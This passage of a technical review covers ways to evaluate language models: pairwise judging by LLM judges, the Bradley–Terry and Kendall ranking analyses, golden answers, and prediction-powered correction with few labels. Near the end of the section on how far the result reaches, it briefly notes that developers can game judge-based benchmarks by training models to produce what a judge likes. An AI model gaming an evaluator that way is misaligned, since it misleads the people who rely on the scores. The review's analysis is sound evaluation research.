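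The researchers tested the method on three existing collections of pairwise preferences, revealing each verdict only when the method selected that comparison. They scored each ranking by the percentage of preferences that agree with its order, so a random ranking scores 50%. The table shows the results with quicksort.

| Collection | Models | Verdicts used | Agreement | Agreement of Bradley–Terry with all verdicts |
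|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

The method used about 7% to 22% of the verdicts and lost between 0.3 and 1.6 percentage points of agreement. The loss on LMArena is larger than it looks, because a random ranking is only 12.6 points below the Bradley–Terry ranking. An older method that stops once the models' win rates are far enough apart used 52% to 73% of the verdicts and produced worse rankings.

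Varying the error rate by matchup helped a good deal. With the same error rate for every matchup, quicksort used 11.5% to 29.7% of the verdicts. Choosing the questions helped less, requiring fewer verdicts than random selection in only 57% to 59% of trials on single matchups.

The main results also omit an obvious baseline, a Bradley–Terry fit to a random tenth of the verdicts. Large collections contain more verdicts than a good ranking needs, so simply collecting fewer may achieve part of the saving. On two of their benchmarks, Remeli and Hardt collected only a random 20% to 30% of the possible comparisons, and their rankings were about as close to the accuracy order as on benchmarks where they collected them all.

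**Human and model verdicts.** Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues designed their method for human verdicts, which are slow and expensive. If a person charges $1 per verdict, avoiding 90% of 32,472 comparisons saves about $29,000. Avoiding 90% of the calls to the mid-range judge from the budget above saves only $205. If the model that chooses the questions has to read 100 questions of 150 tokens each before every remaining verdict, it costs about $195 at the same price, which is nearly all of the saving. The evaluator also loses the batch discount, because each choice depends on the previous verdict. With a model judge, using only the stopping rule makes more sense, because it takes just a few multiplications. But the rule guarantees only that the evaluator finds the model the judge prefers, so if the judge is biased, the evaluator will still be confident in the wrong model.

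### Questions that separate models and questions that don't

Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024) looked for useful questions by examining the answers. In *Compare without Despair*, they had people compare two models' summaries of 100 news articles. The raters saw five different pairs of summaries for each article, because a model writes a somewhat different summary each time. The raters picked the same model only 46% of the time. If an evaluator stores one answer per model, a different sample might therefore have reversed the verdict.

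Ghosh and colleagues propose a measure called separability to find questions where this is less likely:

separability = similarity of answers within the more uniform model − similarity of answers between the two models

Separability is high if at least one model writes much the same answer every time and the other model's answers differ from it. Both human raters and model judges were more consistent on questions with high separability. The drawback is that measuring it requires extra answers, and the researchers generated five per model for each question. Simply choosing questions on which two answers share few words doesn't seem to work. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tried this, it needed fewer verdicts than random selection in only 41% to 44% of trials.

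An evaluator may also want to know how often model A beats model B on each question, which requires generating and judging new answers several times. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, estimate model A's win rate on each question and how uncertain that estimate is. After every result, they choose to run the question on which one more result should reduce the overall uncertainty most.

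Suppose the evaluator wants to count the questions on which A wins more than half the time. A question that A has won ten times out of ten needs no more runs, but one it has won five times out of ten does. On the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench, with GPT-4o-mini against GPT-4.1 nano, choosing which questions to rerun in this way took less than half as many answers as running every question equally often. It helped little on a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, because the model behaved the same way on nearly every request, so no request was much more informative than another.

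## Whether the rankings agree with golden answers

Remeli and Hardt tested whether pairwise verdicts rank models in order of accuracy. They hid the golden answers to five benchmarks from the judge, then compared its rankings with the models' accuracy. They presented the study at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

### A test on five benchmarks

Remeli and Hardt used MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, SimpleQA and 17 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning problems. MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and seven of the BBH tasks are normally multiple choice. For these, they removed the options, so the models had to write out their answers. They left out questions that make no sense without options, such as odd-one-out questions.

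The researchers measured accuracy with each benchmark's usual method. On the multiple-choice questions, a program compared the chosen option with the golden answer. On GSM8K and SimpleQA, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b checked the written answers against the golden ones.

The main judge, the smaller gpt-oss-20b, chose between two answers without a golden answer, and a Bradley–Terry fit turned its verdicts into a ranking. The number of verdicts ranged from about 5,000 on GPQA Diamond to 115,000 on BBH. The table compares this ranking with the accuracy order. The last column, calculated from Kendall's tau, shows how the same model did with direct judging.

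| Benchmark | Questions | Models | Model pairs in the wrong order | Kendall distance, pairs | Kendall distance, direct judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 492 | 12 | 4 of 66 | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 126 | 10 | 4 of 45 | 8.9% | 6.7% |
| GSM8K | 1,318 | 27 | 26 of 351 | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| BBH | 4,583 | 13 | 6 of 78 | 7.7% | 5.1% |
| SimpleQA | 500 | 11 | 11 of 55 | 20.0% | 38.2% |

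On four benchmarks, the pairwise ranking put only 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order, but on SimpleQA it put 20% in the wrong order. The study's abstract reports a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with the accuracy rankings. This can't be true of SimpleQA on its own, because the correlation can't be higher than 0.87 when 11 of the 55 pairs among 11 models are in the wrong order.

Direct judging did slightly better than pairwise selection on the same four benchmarks but much worse on SimpleQA. The case for pairwise selection therefore depends largely on how the methods compare when the judge doesn't know the answers.

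### Judges that know few of the answers

SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, and gpt-oss-20b answers only 4.9% of them correctly. When gpt-oss-20b is the judge, its direct judgments put 38.2% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with only 20% for its pairwise verdicts. This is the study's most striking result because evaluators most need a method without golden answers when the questions are too hard for their judge.

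Remeli and Hardt repeated the test with four other judges. The table gives Kendall's tau with the accuracy ranking, for SimpleQA and averaged over all five benchmarks. (The 0.56 for gpt-oss-20b corresponds to 12 wrong pairs, one more than in the main results.)

| Judge | Own accuracy on SimpleQA | SimpleQA, pairs | SimpleQA, direct | All five, pairs | All five, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
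| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6% | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Phi-4 | 4.5% | 0.16 | −0.48 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, direct judging was slightly better on average than pairwise selection, and on SimpleQA it put only one pair of models in the wrong order. A judge that can answer the question correctly gains little from seeing a second model's answer. Having to choose can even add noise, because the judge must pick one answer when both are right.

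Pairwise selection beat direct judging with three of the four weak judges on SimpleQA, but this is limited evidence that it works better. With gpt-oss-120b, it ordered only one or two more pairs of models correctly. The pairwise rankings from Phi-4 and Gemma were hardly better than random, since a random order of 11 models reaches a tau of 0.24 about one time in six. Only the two gpt-oss models, which come from the same developer, produced useful pairwise rankings despite knowing few of the answers.

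Phi-4's negative score for direct judging on SimpleQA came from mislabeling responses that declined to answer. The Claude models declined 36% to 62% of the time. SimpleQA accuracy counts only attempted questions, so declining doesn't lower it. Phi-4 was supposed to label these responses as not attempted, but it marked 76.7% of them as incorrect, which pushed models that declined often down its ranking. The researchers had removed declined answers from the pairs, so Phi-4 could not make this mistake when judging pairs. On MMLU-Pro, however, Phi-4's tau was 0.91 with pairs and −0.09 with direct judging, so declined answers on SimpleQA don't explain the whole advantage of pairwise judging.

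Gemma showed the reverse pattern on SimpleQA. It accepted nearly every answer, but the few it rejected came mostly from the weakest models. It rejected only 1.2% to 2.2% of the answers from the three most accurate models.

The strongest models gave about half as many wrong answers as the weakest, but Gemma rejected only about a tenth as many answers from the strongest models as from the weakest. The strong models' wrong answers were evidently more convincing, which helped Gemma rank the models but made its marks on individual answers less accurate.

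### Why uninformative pairs do little harm

A pair is *discriminative* if exactly one of its two answers is correct. Almost 58% of the study's pairs were not.

To see why the ranking survives this, suppose model A is more accurate than model B by g. The judge picks the correct answer on a share r of the discriminative pairs. The other pairs make up a share N of the total, and A wins a share s of them. A's share of wins minus B's is then

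g × (2r − 1) + N × (2s − 1)

If the judge has no systematic preference on the non-discriminative pairs, s is one half and the second term disappears. These pairs then add noise but don't favour either model.

A biased judge can rank two models correctly when their accuracy differs widely but fail when it is close. Suppose A is 20 percentage points more accurate than B, the judge is right on 85% of discriminative pairs, and 58% of all pairs are non-discriminative. Discriminative pairs then give A a net lead of 0.2 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.14, so B would have to win 62% of the non-discriminative pairs to tie. If A is only 1 point more accurate, B needs just 50.6%.

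The more accurate model also tended to win the non-discriminative pairs. When Remeli and Hardt fitted a ranking to these pairs alone, the average tau fell only from 0.80 to 0.68 (a Kendall distance of 16%).

Using only the discriminative pairs reduced the distance from 7.4% to 3.4% on GSM8K and from 7.7% to 3.8% on BBH. It did not help on SimpleQA or GPQA Diamond, possibly because only 3,061 and 1,956 pairs remained. Evaluators without golden answers can't make this selection because they don't know which pairs are discriminative.

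### The echo experiment

Remeli and Hardt identified one cue, which they call *echo*, that helps the judge on non-discriminative pairs. Some models keep writing after their final answer. They repeat their last sentence, or make up more questions in the same format and answer them. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b to look for echo in the BBH answers, and it flagged 65% of them. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 97.8% for Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model.

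Answers with echo lost more comparisons, but they were also more often wrong, so the losses could be due to the mistakes rather than the echo. To test the effect of echo alone, the researchers took 500 pairs of BBH answers without echo and had o3 judge each pair in its original form, with three more copies of the question and answer added to the end of answer A, and with the copies added to the end of answer B instead.

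| Version | How often o3 chose A |
|---|---|
| No echo | 65% |
| Echo added to A | 29% |
| Echo added to B | 81% |

Moving the echo from B to A lowered A's share of the verdicts by 52 percentage points, although the content of both answers stayed the same. On the 108 discriminative pairs, where one answer was right and the other wrong, the difference was only 7 points, which could be chance. On these pairs, correctness evidently affected o3's verdicts more than the echo did.

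With so few discriminative pairs, the data are compatible with an effect of up to 21 points. The experiment also used o3 as the judge, which is much stronger than gpt-oss-20b, the judge that produced the main rankings. A weaker judge may rely on echo more often when it can't tell which answer is correct.

Exactly one of the two answers had echo in 46.7% of the non-discriminative BBH pairs, so this cue could have influenced judges' choices in those pairs. It helped the ranking because the models that failed to stop were usually also less accurate. On a leaderboard of strong models that all stop properly, judges could not use this cue, and non-discriminative pairs might be less informative about accuracy.

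### Correcting for style and self-preference

Remeli and Hardt also fitted rankings that corrected for length and formatting, for the judge's preference for its own model family, and for both together. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, agreement with accuracy improved somewhat on MMLU-Pro and changed little elsewhere. The effects were similarly small with the other judges. They conclude that these biases can distort absolute measurements but have much less effect on the order of the models.

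This is stronger evidence about style than about self-preference, because a single judge's verdicts can't separate self-preference from the real strength of the judge's model family. The result for style may also depend on the task. Xu and colleagues found that correcting for length improved AlpacaEval rankings much more. AlpacaEval uses open-ended requests, where a judge can easily mistake a longer answer for a better one. Remeli and Hardt asked only about correctness, on questions with definite answers, so length had less chance to influence the verdict.

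### How far the result reaches

The researchers removed models that rarely gave a usable answer and models that did no better than a low baseline. They also removed one model from any two whose accuracy differed by less than 1 percentage point, which eliminated 22.2% of the models on average. Models with similar accuracy are the hardest to rank, so removing them could have made the agreement look better than it is.

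To check this, Remeli and Hardt repeated the GSM8K experiment with the close models included, which raised the number of models from 27 to 41 and the number of comparisons from 100,000 to 250,000. Kendall's tau fell from 0.85 to 0.82, and from 0.91 to 0.88 for direct judging, so the main result doesn't depend on the filter.

However, the rerun provides little evidence of how well the judge orders models with similar accuracy. The 41 models form 820 pairs, most of them with clearly different accuracy. If each of the 14 restored models had one close neighbour and the judge ordered each of these pairs at random, this would add about seven errors and raise the Kendall distance by less than 1 percentage point. Tau over all the models can therefore be high even if the judge is guessing on the closest ones.

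Golden answers don't reliably rank models with similar accuracy either. This test used 126 questions from GPQA Diamond, so a difference of 1 percentage point is only one or two questions. Some apparent errors in the pairwise ranking may be sampling errors in the accuracy ranking.

The accuracy rankings for MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond also came from the multiple-choice versions, while the judge compared free-form answers. Chandak and colleagues found that model rankings can differ between the two formats. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Gemma 3 27B fell considerably in the ranking when it had to write its own answers.

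Models can sometimes find the right option in a multiple-choice question without solving the problem. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B to answer MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and it reached 41% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance. Some of the disagreement that Remeli and Hardt measured may therefore come from the multiple-choice format rather than the judge.

All five benchmarks have questions with checkable answers. Remeli and Hardt say it is still unknown whether pairwise rankings reflect correctness in open-ended tasks. They also did not test models trained to win comparisons instead of solving the task. Developers can game a benchmark that relies on a judge by training a model to produce what the judge likes.

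### The case for golden answers

The main argument for golden answers is that judges make many mistakes without them. After their test on MATH, Chandak and colleagues had people grade 800 answers from four leading models on free-form versions of MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The graders used web searches and calculators and spent more than a minute per answer on average.

Language models agreed with the graders better when they matched answers to golden answers than when they judged answers directly. With matching, even the small Qwen3 4B agreed with the graders almost as well as the graders agreed with one another. When DeepSeek v3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged directly, more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers.

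*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found similar leniency in 12 judges that rated single answers without a golden answer. Their ratings clustered near the top of the scale because most answers look good in isolation. Pairwise selection partly avoids this, since a judge that is equally lenient towards both answers still has to choose one. Chandak and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against direct judging, but not necessarily against pairwise selection.

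In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) also tested pairwise verdicts. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with golden answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Human experts marked 1,200 answers from six models. The researchers formed 604 discriminative pairs from these answers and showed each pair to five judges in both orders.

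They then separated the questions each judge had answered correctly itself from those it got wrong. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judges' pairwise verdicts and the experts, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Judge had been right, no golden answer | Judge had been right, golden answer | Judge had been wrong, no golden answer | Judge had been wrong, golden answer |
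|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Every judge agreed with the experts much less on questions it had answered incorrectly, and golden answers restored most of the agreement. Qwen2.5 7B with a golden answer did at least as well as the much stronger GPT-4o without one. Comparing two answers therefore still requires knowledge of the subject.

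Giving a judge its own answer as the reference can make its judgments worse. On questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, doing so lowered its kappa from 0.30 to 0.16. GPT-4o was comparing both candidates with a wrong answer, so it could easily prefer the one that shared its mistake.

*JudgeBench* also found a close link between solving and judging. Its creators had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They paired right answers with wrong ones to make 350 pairs that differed little in style. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and scored a point only if its combined verdicts favoured the right answer. Two conflicting verdicts counted as an error.

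| Model | Questions solved | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% |

The overall figures are close, but there are large differences between subjects. In mathematics, GPT-4o solved 58.9% of the problems and judged 75.0% of the pairs correctly, probably because spotting a mistake in a calculation is easier than avoiding one. In programming, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the problems but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly.

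The creators describe GPT-4o's 56.6% as only slightly better than random guessing. This is too harsh, because their scoring requires a judge to be right in both orders, and one that guessed afresh each time would manage that on only 25% of pairs. A judge that guessed once per pair and kept the same answer in both orders would score 50%.

Newer judges do much better. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, reached 80.9% under the same rule. In later tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 96.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 95.6%. These tests used one verdict per pair, which is more lenient, but GPT-4o reached only 66.7% under the same scoring, so leniency can't explain most of the improvement. The questions are now easy for the best judges, but the problem will return with harder questions, which are needed because testing the best models requires questions that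 they often get wrong.

### When golden answers are wrong or not the only ones

Golden answers can be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 golden answers that GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were incorrect or had faulty reasoning. They also gave judges deliberately wrong golden answers on questions that GPT-4o could solve. The judges' average kappa was 0.69 with correct golden answers written by people, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with wrong ones. GPT-4o's answers worked almost as well as people's (0.61) once experts had confirmed they were right.

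Many questions also have more than one good answer. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their questions because, without the answer options, they were too vague or had several correct answers. Their results don't apply to tasks such as translation and summarization.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested the effect of showing a judge a golden answer on two kinds of task. When each question had one acceptable answer, seeing it raised the judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers) from 0.645 to 0.919. Some of this gain is almost automatic, because a correct answer repeats the golden one. When the judge checked summaries for errors, seeing one good summary led it to flag more correct sentences as errors. This increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods, so the evidence of harm is weak.

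Even when there is only one golden answer, a strong judge may not benefit from seeing it. In *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), six judges scored plans for using software tools. A program calculated the true scores by comparing each plan with a golden one, and a judge is unnecessary when a program can do this. Showing the golden plan to the judge lowered its agreement with the program by 3.9 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 for GPT-5.4. The researchers suspect that the judges relied too heavily on the golden plan.

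On the hardest requests, each of the six judges agreed with the program between 77% and 82% of the time when it had no golden plan. Verma and colleagues see this as a limit that more capable models can't exceed. But they had made these requests harder by wording them more vaguely without changing the golden plan. A judge may have had no way to tell which of several reasonable plans matched the golden plan.

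### Single verdicts and whole rankings

The two sides' results seem to conflict because they measure different things. Chandak and colleagues, Krumdick and colleagues, and *JudgeBench* measure how often a judge is right about an individual answer or pair. Remeli and Hardt test whether thousands of verdicts put the models in the right order. *JudgeBench* can't test that order, because a single model wrote both answers in each of its pairs.

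A judge can rank two models correctly even if it often picks the wrong answer in individual pairs. Suppose a judge picks the correct answer on 65% of discriminative pairs, which is roughly what GPT-4o's kappa of 0.30 means if there are no ties. Suppose also that its errors are random and that it guesses on all other pairs. If model A is 20 percentage points more accurate than model B, A's lead in wins is 0.2 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.06, so A wins 53% of comparisons. The judge then puts A ahead about 91% of the time with 500 questions, and more than 99% of the time with 2,000. But for a user who needs to know which of two particular answers is correct, the same judge is wrong 35% of the time.

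This reasoning fails if the errors aren't random. GPT-4o's kappa dropped when it was given its own wrong answers, which suggests that some aren't, because a judge tends to prefer answers that repeat its own mistakes. A less accurate model can therefore rank first if it often makes the same mistakes as the judge.

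## Combining pairwise choices with a small set of golden answers or human verdicts

An evaluator can find out whether a judge favours the wrong model by checking a small random sample of its verdicts against trusted labels, which can be human verdicts on the same pairs of answers or marks based on golden answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual design, which combines a large set of questions that only the judge has assessed with a small set that also has labels. The evaluator uses the difference between the judge's verdicts and the labels on the small set to correct the result on the large one.

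### Correcting a win rate

Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 2,000 questions and prefers A on 60% of them. On 200 other questions, drawn at random from the same source, the judge prefers A on 61% and the labels favour A on 55%. The judge therefore overrates A by 6 percentage points on the labelled questions, and the evaluator subtracts this from the large result:

corrected win rate = 60% − (61% − 55%) = 54%

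Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It works whatever the cause of the judge's bias, but the labelled questions must be a random sample. Experts might label only the questions they find easy, and the judge may make fewer errors on those than on the rest.

With N questions that only the judge has assessed and n labelled ones, the uncertainty has two parts:

variance = Var(verdict) / N + Var(label − verdict) / n

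Suppose the judge disagrees with the labels on 30 of the 200 questions, wrongly preferring A on 21 and B on 9. The variance is then 0.24 / 2,000 + 0.146 / 200 ≈ 0.00085, which gives a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points from the 200 labels alone. About 86% of this variance comes from the labelled sample, so thousands more judge verdicts would hardly reduce the error. The judge's 2,000 verdicts alone have a standard error of only 1.1 points, but they estimate how often the judge prefers A rather than how often the labels would.

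A poor judge can make the estimate worse. If it disagrees with the labels on 60 questions instead of 30, with the same 6-point bias, the standard error rises to 4.0 points, and the evaluator would do better to ignore it. The solution is to give the judge a weight λ:

corrected win rate = 55% + λ × (60% − 61%)

A weight of 1 gives the full correction, and a weight of 0 uses only the labels. For the judge with 30 disagreements, the best weight is about 0.65, which lowers the standard error to 2.6 points, the same as with 360 labels alone. For the judge with 60 disagreements, the best weight is 0.36, and the 200 labels give the same precision as about 230 labels alone.

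### Why a judge can at best double the labels

The value of the verdicts depends on their correlation ρ with the labels. Even with unlimited verdicts, each label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that no other unbiased method can do better if scores are either 0 or 1, the questions are a random sample and the method doesn't model the content of the questions.

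The paper's main result concerns judges that are no better than the model they evaluate. Suppose the judge marks a share r of the model's answers correctly, and the model's true score is b. If r is at least 0.5 and no higher than b, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at best double the effective number of labels.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge marks 90 of the 100 answers correctly, so the judge makes as many errors as the model. The table shows how the judge's errors affect how useful its marks are.

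| The judge's ten errors | Answers it rejects | Most that one label can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| It rejects ten right answers | 20, of which 10 are wrong | 1.8 |
| It rejects five right answers and accepts five wrong ones | 10, of which 5 are wrong | 1.25 |
| It accepts all ten wrong answers | none | 1 |

Even in the best case, half of the answers the judge rejects are correct. The third judge accepts everything, so its marks contain no information even though it is right 90% of the time.

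The limit is stricter if the new model correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some others. When each question has only two possible answers and the judge marks answers by whether they match its own, a label combined with the judge's scores is worth at most 1.125 labels used alone. Such a model loses a mark each time it correctly answers a question the judge gets wrong, so the judge's uncorrected scores rank these models in the reverse order of their accuracy.

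The limit on the gain rises to four if the judge makes half as many errors as the model being evaluated, and to ten if it makes a fifth as many. In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gain exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no marks increased the gain somewhat. It then slightly exceeded two when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B, but not when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

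Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, report a much larger gain with a strong judge. Claude Opus 4.6 judged three weaker models on eight benchmarks, using 500 questions from each. The researchers combined its scores for single answers, its pairwise verdicts against three anchors and other signals, such as the evaluated model's stated confidence. They then estimated accuracy separately for different groups of questions, such as those at each level of difficulty. With 50 to 200 labels, the mean squared error was about 5.5 times smaller than with labels alone. When they used only the judge's scores for single answers, it was just 1.05 times smaller.

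The factor of 5.5 applies to accuracy on those 500 questions. For accuracy on new questions of the same kind, the factor is at most 2.5, because 200 labels can't give a better estimate than labels for all 500 would.

The limit of two often doesn't apply to win rates. It holds only if the judge's agreement with the labels is no higher than the model's score, and a judge can easily be right on 85% of pairs when the model's win rate is 55%. The formula with ρ² still holds. If the win rate is near 50% and the judge errs equally often in both directions, ρ = 2r − 1, where r is the share of pairs the judge gets right. Each label combined with the judge's verdicts is then worth at most 1.2 labels used alone if the judge is right 70% of the time, 1.6 at 80%, 2.8 at 90% and 5.3 at 95%. When Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, the gain stayed below two for all six models.

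### Why rankings can still be good

The factor-of-two limit concerns the number of labels needed to estimate a score without bias. A ranking only has to put the models in the right order, so a bias that affects all models equally does no harm. Random errors also preserve the order if there are enough questions. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that gave the right answer to 60% of the MMLU questions and picked a wrong one at random for the rest. It ranked ten leading models almost perfectly. Llama 3 70B answered 79% of the questions correctly, but as a judge it put many of the same models in the wrong order because its errors weren't random.

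In the worst case, a judge that agrees with the labels on a share r of answers is sure to rank two models correctly only if their scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 90% agreement, the gap must exceed 20 percentage points. Real judges usually do much better than this worst case, as Remeli and Hardt's rankings without labels show. But an evaluator needs some labels to know whether a particular judge's errors are harmless.

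If only the models' order matters, the evaluator can apply the correction directly to the difference between two models' scores. This can be more precise than correcting each score separately, because some of the judge's errors affect both models and cancel out. But Dorner and colleagues warn that choosing the best weights for each pair separately can produce results that don't fit a single ranking.

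### Using the evaluated model's own choices

Sometimes the evaluator has all the golden answers but too few questions. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so one answer changes a model's accuracy by more than 3 percentage points. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer*, try to reduce this noise by having the evaluated model choose between two solutions written by other models. Their idea is that a model may recognize the better solution to a problem it can't solve itself.

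For each question, the method has five steps:

1. The evaluated model answers the question, and the evaluator marks the answer 1 or 0 using the golden answer.
2. Other models write two solutions, and the evaluated model chooses the better one.
3. Gemini 3 Flash reads the question, the two solutions and the choice, and predicts the probability that the evaluated model's own answer was right.
4. The evaluator repeats steps 2 and 3 with ten new pairs of solutions and averages the ten predictions.
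5. The adjusted mark is the original mark, plus the average prediction, minus the prediction from step 3.

The estimated accuracy is the average of the adjusted marks. For example, if the model's answer is right, the first prediction is 0.8 and the average of the other ten is 0.7, the adjusted mark is 1 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.9. The method lowers the mark because the first choice made the model look better than usual on this question, so it treats the right answer as partly luck. The adjustment adds no bias, because the first pair of solutions comes from the same source as the other ten, so their predictions have the same expected value.

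Dong and colleagues tested ten models on part of each benchmark and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full benchmark. The table shows the average error in percentage points, calculated from their results for each model. Either GPT-5 mini wrote both solutions, or it wrote one and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the other.

| Benchmark | Questions used | Ordinary accuracy | Both solutions from GPT-5 mini | Solutions from two models |
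|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50 of 198 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 15 of 30 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | 100 of 1,319 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The adjustment brought 53 of the 60 estimates closer to the full result. On GPQA Diamond, Llama 3.3 70B scored 32% on the 50 questions and 47% on the full set, and the adjusted estimates were 37% to 38%. Six estimates got worse. In one of these, a model scored 73.3% on both the half and the full AIME set, but the adjustment with solutions from two models raised its estimate to 78.7%.

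It isn't clear why the method works so well. It reduces the variance only if, for a given question, the model's choice is related to whether its own answer was right. Dong and colleagues expect such a relation because the same model produces both. But if the answer and the choice come from separate calls, the two are independent once the question is fixed, so a lucky answer shouldn't make a good choice more likely, and the theory predicts no gain. The results also come from one sample of questions per benchmark, so they don't directly measure how much the variance fell.

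### Rankings from human votes and a judge

The same correction works for a ranking based on human preferences. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) combines a few human verdicts with many from a judge to give each model a range of ranks that contains its true rank with a chosen probability. On Chatbot Arena votes for 12 models, these ranges were more likely to contain the true ranks than ranges based only on the judge.

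Their method assumes that the evaluator fixes the sampling in advance, but voting sites often use earlier votes to choose the next pair of models, for instance by showing the leading models more often. Sargent, Sun and colleagues adapt the correction to this case with a method called PP-Rank in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). They note that votes alone can leave a ranking very uncertain. In October 2026, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard had a range of possible ranks from 1 to 29.

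PP-Rank uses a judge's predictions for every pair of models on many prompts that nobody has voted on. It corrects these predictions with the differences between human votes and the judge's predictions on the prompts that have votes. It divides each correction by the probability that the site chose that pair, so a vote gets a weight of 5 if its pair had a 20% chance of selection and 50 if it had a 2% chance. Without these weights, the pairs shown most often would have too much influence on the scores.

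The researchers tested PP-Rank on answers from ten models, with 10,000 votes and 30,000 prompts that only the judge had assessed. The votes came from a reward model, which is trained to score answers, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with real people. When the simulated site chose pairs at random, votes alone identified the best model with confidence in 38% of trials. Choosing pairs that could settle which model was best raised this to 52%, and adding the judge with PP-Rank raised it to 74%.

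In another test, where the site mostly showed the current top five models, PP-Rank reduced the mean squared error of the Bradley–Terry scores by 35.6% compared with votes alone. Matching that accuracy with votes alone would take about 1.6 times as many votes. An earlier correction method ignored the selection probabilities, and for at least one pair of models, its 90% confidence intervals for the difference in scores never contained the true value. PP-Rank's intervals contained it at least 88% of the time for every pair.

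Sargent and colleagues also prove that a judge can't fully replace human votes on a pair of models when people's preferences are partly random. Suppose people prefer A to B with the same unknown probability on every prompt, and the site's chance of selecting this pair falls towards zero. Then no well-behaved estimate of the preference probability can improve at the usual rate, at which 100 times as many votes make the error ten times smaller.

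For example, if a site collects 10,000 votes and 1% of them are on this pair, it has 100 relevant votes and a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the pair's share stays at 1%, a million total votes would reduce the error to about 0.5 points. But if its share falls to 0.01%, the site still has only 100 relevant votes and an error of about 5 points. A fixed judge can't replace the missing votes, because measuring how far its predictions differ from people's preferences requires asking people.

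The proof concerns the win rate of one pair rather than the order of all the models, and it doesn't rule out slower improvement. It also doesn't apply to a judge that reproduces every individual human verdict, which would make votes unnecessary. Real judges can't do this because people disagree.

A good judge can still reduce how often a site has to show answers from expensive models. In a simulation with four models priced from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens, PP-Rank cut costs by 52.6% when the judge's predictions matched the true preference probabilities, with about the same precision as votes alone. The saving fell to 14.3% when the predictions were an equal mix of the true probabilities and misleading ones.

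### Calibrated win rates

Subtracting the judge's average error applies the same correction to narrow and strong preferences. An evaluator can instead use the labels to calibrate each judge score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) does this for scores of single answers, and *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) adapts the method to win rates.

Let z be the judge's margin, for instance its score for A's answer minus its score for B's. On the labelled pairs, the evaluator fits a curve for the probability that the label favours A:

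m(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βz))

The calibrated win rate is the average of m(z) over all pairs, including those without labels. Swapping A and B turns m(z) into 1 − m(z), so the two models' win rates add up to 1.

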